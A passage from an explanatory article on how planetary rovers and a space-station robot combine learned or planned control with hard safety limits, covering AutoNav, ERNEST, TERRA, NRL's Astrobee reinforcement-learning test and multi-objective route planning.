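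Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. NASA's map of the second drive shows seven waypoints, roughly 35 to 40 metres apart, and the rover's track stayed very close to the plan. JPL's account doesn't mention AutoNav by name, but its animation shows the rover evaluating several paths as it drove. The model therefore set the general route, and the onboard software planned the path between waypoints.

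The model planned from existing images and data, and neither it nor the rover learned by trial and error on Mars, so this was not reinforcement learning. Two successful drives show that a model can plan a usable route, but without a human plan for the same ground, we can't tell whether its route was safer or faster than a human's.

### Where learning could fit into AutoNav

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) proposes using a learned program to help sort ENav's candidate paths, which ACE would still check. If the program put a blocked path at the top of the list, the rover would waste a check and move on to the next path. In the example above, a better ranking would have put D first and saved the rover from taking C.

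This arrangement resembles a shield, but it is only a research proposal, so AutoNav's record on Mars is not evidence of how well the learned ranking would work there.

### ERNEST and the 16 miles

Engineers at JPL are also using reinforcement learning to teach a prototype rover, ERNEST, how to move. The rover weighs 75 kilograms and has four wheels and two powered suspension joints that let it shift its weight between wheels or lift any one of them. Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension*, trained separate policies for different kinds of terrain in simulation, then merged them into a single neural network that follows a given path. The network uses the rover's cameras, joint positions and the forces on its wheels.

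The researchers varied the simulated conditions and added sensor noise so that the policy would work on the real rover, and it did so without further training. ERNEST crossed rocks, sand ripples and a step as high as its wheels. On a 20-degree slope of dry sand, the learned controller used 37% less energy than the passive suspension for the same transport work, even though it also powered the extra joints. On wet sand, the passive suspension got completely stuck.

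Learning here helps the rover cross difficult ground but doesn't help it decide whether to try. Of the four ways to the outcrop, it could lower the loss probability of Direct, but someone would still have to choose between Direct and Detour.

The simulator modelled soft soil, but the soil kept its shape after a wheel passed, so the simulated rover couldn't dig itself into a rut. This matters for sand traps, and Bouton and colleagues call it a significant difference between the simulation and reality.

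In March 2026, ERNEST drove about 16 miles (26 kilometres) through the Colorado Desert in Southern California, with engineers walking behind it and rarely intervening. According to JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026), it drove for 37 hours over seven days. It averaged about 0.7 kilometres per hour, more than seven times Perseverance's average with AutoNav.

The learned controller probably did not drive those 16 miles. The article and JPL's *Desert Field Test With NASA Advanced Rover Prototype* (2026) both describe the desert test as a trial of navigation software for a possible long-range Moon mission, and neither identifies the controller that moved the wheels and suspension. But when the article came out in June, the team that built ERNEST was only starting to combine its active suspension with long-range navigation. ERNEST can also disconnect the powered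 roll joint and drive on a passive suspension, which saves energy on easy ground. The published evidence for the learned controller is therefore the obstacle tests, and the desert miles shouldn't count towards its safety record.

### A learned policy on the space station

On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) used reinforcement learning to control an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) say in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* that, to their knowledge, this was the first time anyone had used reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space.

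The policy was trained in simulation with PPO. At each step, it received the robot's speed, rate of rotation, and distance and angle from the target, and returned a force and a torque. The robot was rewarded for getting closer to the target position and penalized for moving fast.

The flight test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres. During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software switched from the learned policy to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, and the learned policy docked the robot even though the signal to the ground had dropped out.

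NRL's safeguards included the speed penalty during training, the switch to the standard controller, and extensive tests in simulation and on the ground, according to GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*. In one ground test, an identical Astrobee floated on air bearings across a granite table. An NRL researcher also mentions control barrier functions as an option for future systems.

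The speed penalty is a weighted term in the objective, and the error threshold is a hard limit. The threshold takes effect only after the robot has gone off course, whereas a shield predicts what an action will lead to. The threshold was enough here because a slow robot in free fall can stop and wait, but a rover that has already broken through a crust may gain nothing by stopping.

Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine why the first docking failed, but they suspect a problem with the robot's estimate of its own position. The standard controller relies on the same estimate, so switching to it might not have helped if the error had been larger.

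The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller in the reported tests but stayed within the limits for success. The flight showed that a learned policy can work on the robot's own hardware, but gave no reason to prefer one for these simple manoeuvres. Chapin and colleagues expect learned policies to help in harder cases, such as handling an object of unknown mass or recovering from a failed thruster.

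### Learning new soil in a few attempts

TERRA is a method for adapting a rover to soil that behaves differently from its simulator. Levy, Bouton and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Where It Matters*, tested it on ERNEST. The rover starts with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after a series of actions. Twice a second, a planner tries out more than 1,000 possible action sequences in this model, each ten steps long, and scores them:

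score = discounted sum of (task reward + 0.8 × expected model error that matters for the task)

The second term adds a bonus for actions whose results the rover's model predicts badly, but only if better predictions would help the rover climb. As the model improves, the bonus shrinks and the rover increasingly chooses actions for the task itself.

In simulation, the ERNEST rover reached the top of a 20-degree slope in about 90% of runs by the fifth attempt. The real rover had to climb a 15-degree slope of damp artificial Martian soil. One version of the model had trained on slopes in simulation, but only on ground with very good grip, and it succeeded on the third attempt. Another version, trained without slopes, succeeded on the fifth.

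The earlier attempts had ended with the rover trapped in its own ruts or outside the test area. Five attempts is very few for reinforcement learning, but a rover that gets stuck on its first attempt on Mars might not get another. TERRA's basic score does not rule out actions that might trap the rover, and the exploration bonus can make an uncertain action more likely to be chosen.

In a separate experiment, run only in simulation, Levy and colleagues added a safety rule to stop the rover from tipping over. The rover lost reward when its body rolled more than 10 degrees to one side, and the planner rejected any sequence that it predicted would exceed 15 degrees. Violations of the 15-degree limit fell from 14.2% without the rule to 2.4% with it, while the success rate on the fifth attempt fell only slightly, from 91% to 88%.

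Some violations remain because a hard limit in the planner does not guarantee that the rover stays within it. The planner rejects only the violations that its model predicts, and the rover uses TERRA because that model is wrong about the soil. The planner also averages the best sequences into one before it acts, which can be unsafe even when each sequence is safe on its own. For example, steering left or right of a rut might each be safe, but the average of the two leads straight into it.

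The paper doesn't specify whether 2.4% is a share of attempts or of time steps. If it is a share of attempts, and they are independent, the rover has an 11% chance of breaking the limit at least once in five attempts. The experiment introduced the penalty and the hard limit together, so it doesn't show how much each helped.

### How these designs compare with the formal methods

All three designs combine a graded cost with a hard limit:

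| System | Graded cost | Hard limit | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | Cost of reaching the goal, collision cost | ACE check, keep-out areas, slip limit | 31.9 km on Mars |
| Astrobee policy | Penalty for speed in training | Position or angle error that returns control to the standard controller | About 7 minutes in orbit |
| TERRA with safety rule | Penalty above 10 degrees of roll | No sequence with a predicted roll above 15 degrees | Simulation |

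AutoNav is closest to a shield with a cautious model, because it can reject a path that might be dangerous without establishing that it is. But engineers build a formal shield by working backwards from every unsafe state, while ACE checks one path at a time in the direction of travel. AutoNav also resembles a rulebook with a threshold, since it accepts all paths inside the limits and chooses between them by cost.

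None of these three systems gives the rover or robot a risk budget. AutoNav's published limits are on geometry and slip, so it has no way to compare a 1% and a 2% chance of losing the rover. People make that comparison when they draw a keep-out area, raise a slip limit or give up a target like the bedrock at Midtoya. This avoids estimating a probability that nobody knows, but it makes the trade-off depend on the team's judgement that day.

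As their engineers describe them, neither AutoNav nor the Astrobee policy uses a constrained MDP, a shield computed from a formal model, or a lexicographic objective. Other missions may have used such methods without attracting much notice. The satellite planning by Rommel and colleagues and the exploration tests on Martian elevation maps were both done in simulation.

Spacecraft have used hard constraints before. Chapin and colleagues cite NASA's Deep Space 1, whose onboard planner scheduled observations and turns by searching for plans that satisfied a set of constraints. Conventional controllers then carried out the turns.

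Verification is a major obstacle to using learned policies. Engineers can prove mathematically that a conventional controller is correct, which matters when a spacecraft costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Stewart, who worked on the Astrobee test, told GovCIO Media that there are no good ways to do this for reinforcement learning. He added that the algorithms often need more computing power than a spacecraft has, and that chances to try them in space are rare. Shields could help with verification, because engineers would have to verify only the shield and its model.

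Future rovers may have to make more of these trade-offs themselves. Endurance, a proposed Moon rover, would drive about 2,000 kilometres, too far and too fast for people on Earth to guide it continuously. A 2025 JPL study led by Alberto Candela Garza simulated a similar rover that had to balance science, lighting, safety and keep-out regions. In the simulation, weighted sums of these goals behaved unpredictably, while other ways of combining them followed the intended trade-off more closely and found routes at least as good.

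One of the alternatives, the Tchebychev method, measures how far each option falls short of the ideal on each goal, weights these shortfalls, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the rover example, the ideal is no risk and a return of 100. When Detour returned only 30, no weighted sum could select it. But with a weight of 45 per percentage point of risk, the largest weighted shortfalls are 100 for Stay, 70 for Detour, 90 for Edge and 450 for Direct, so the Tchebychev method selects Detour. The method still trades safety against science. In this study, even the keep-out regions were one of the goals to balance, whereas AutoNav treats them as limits.
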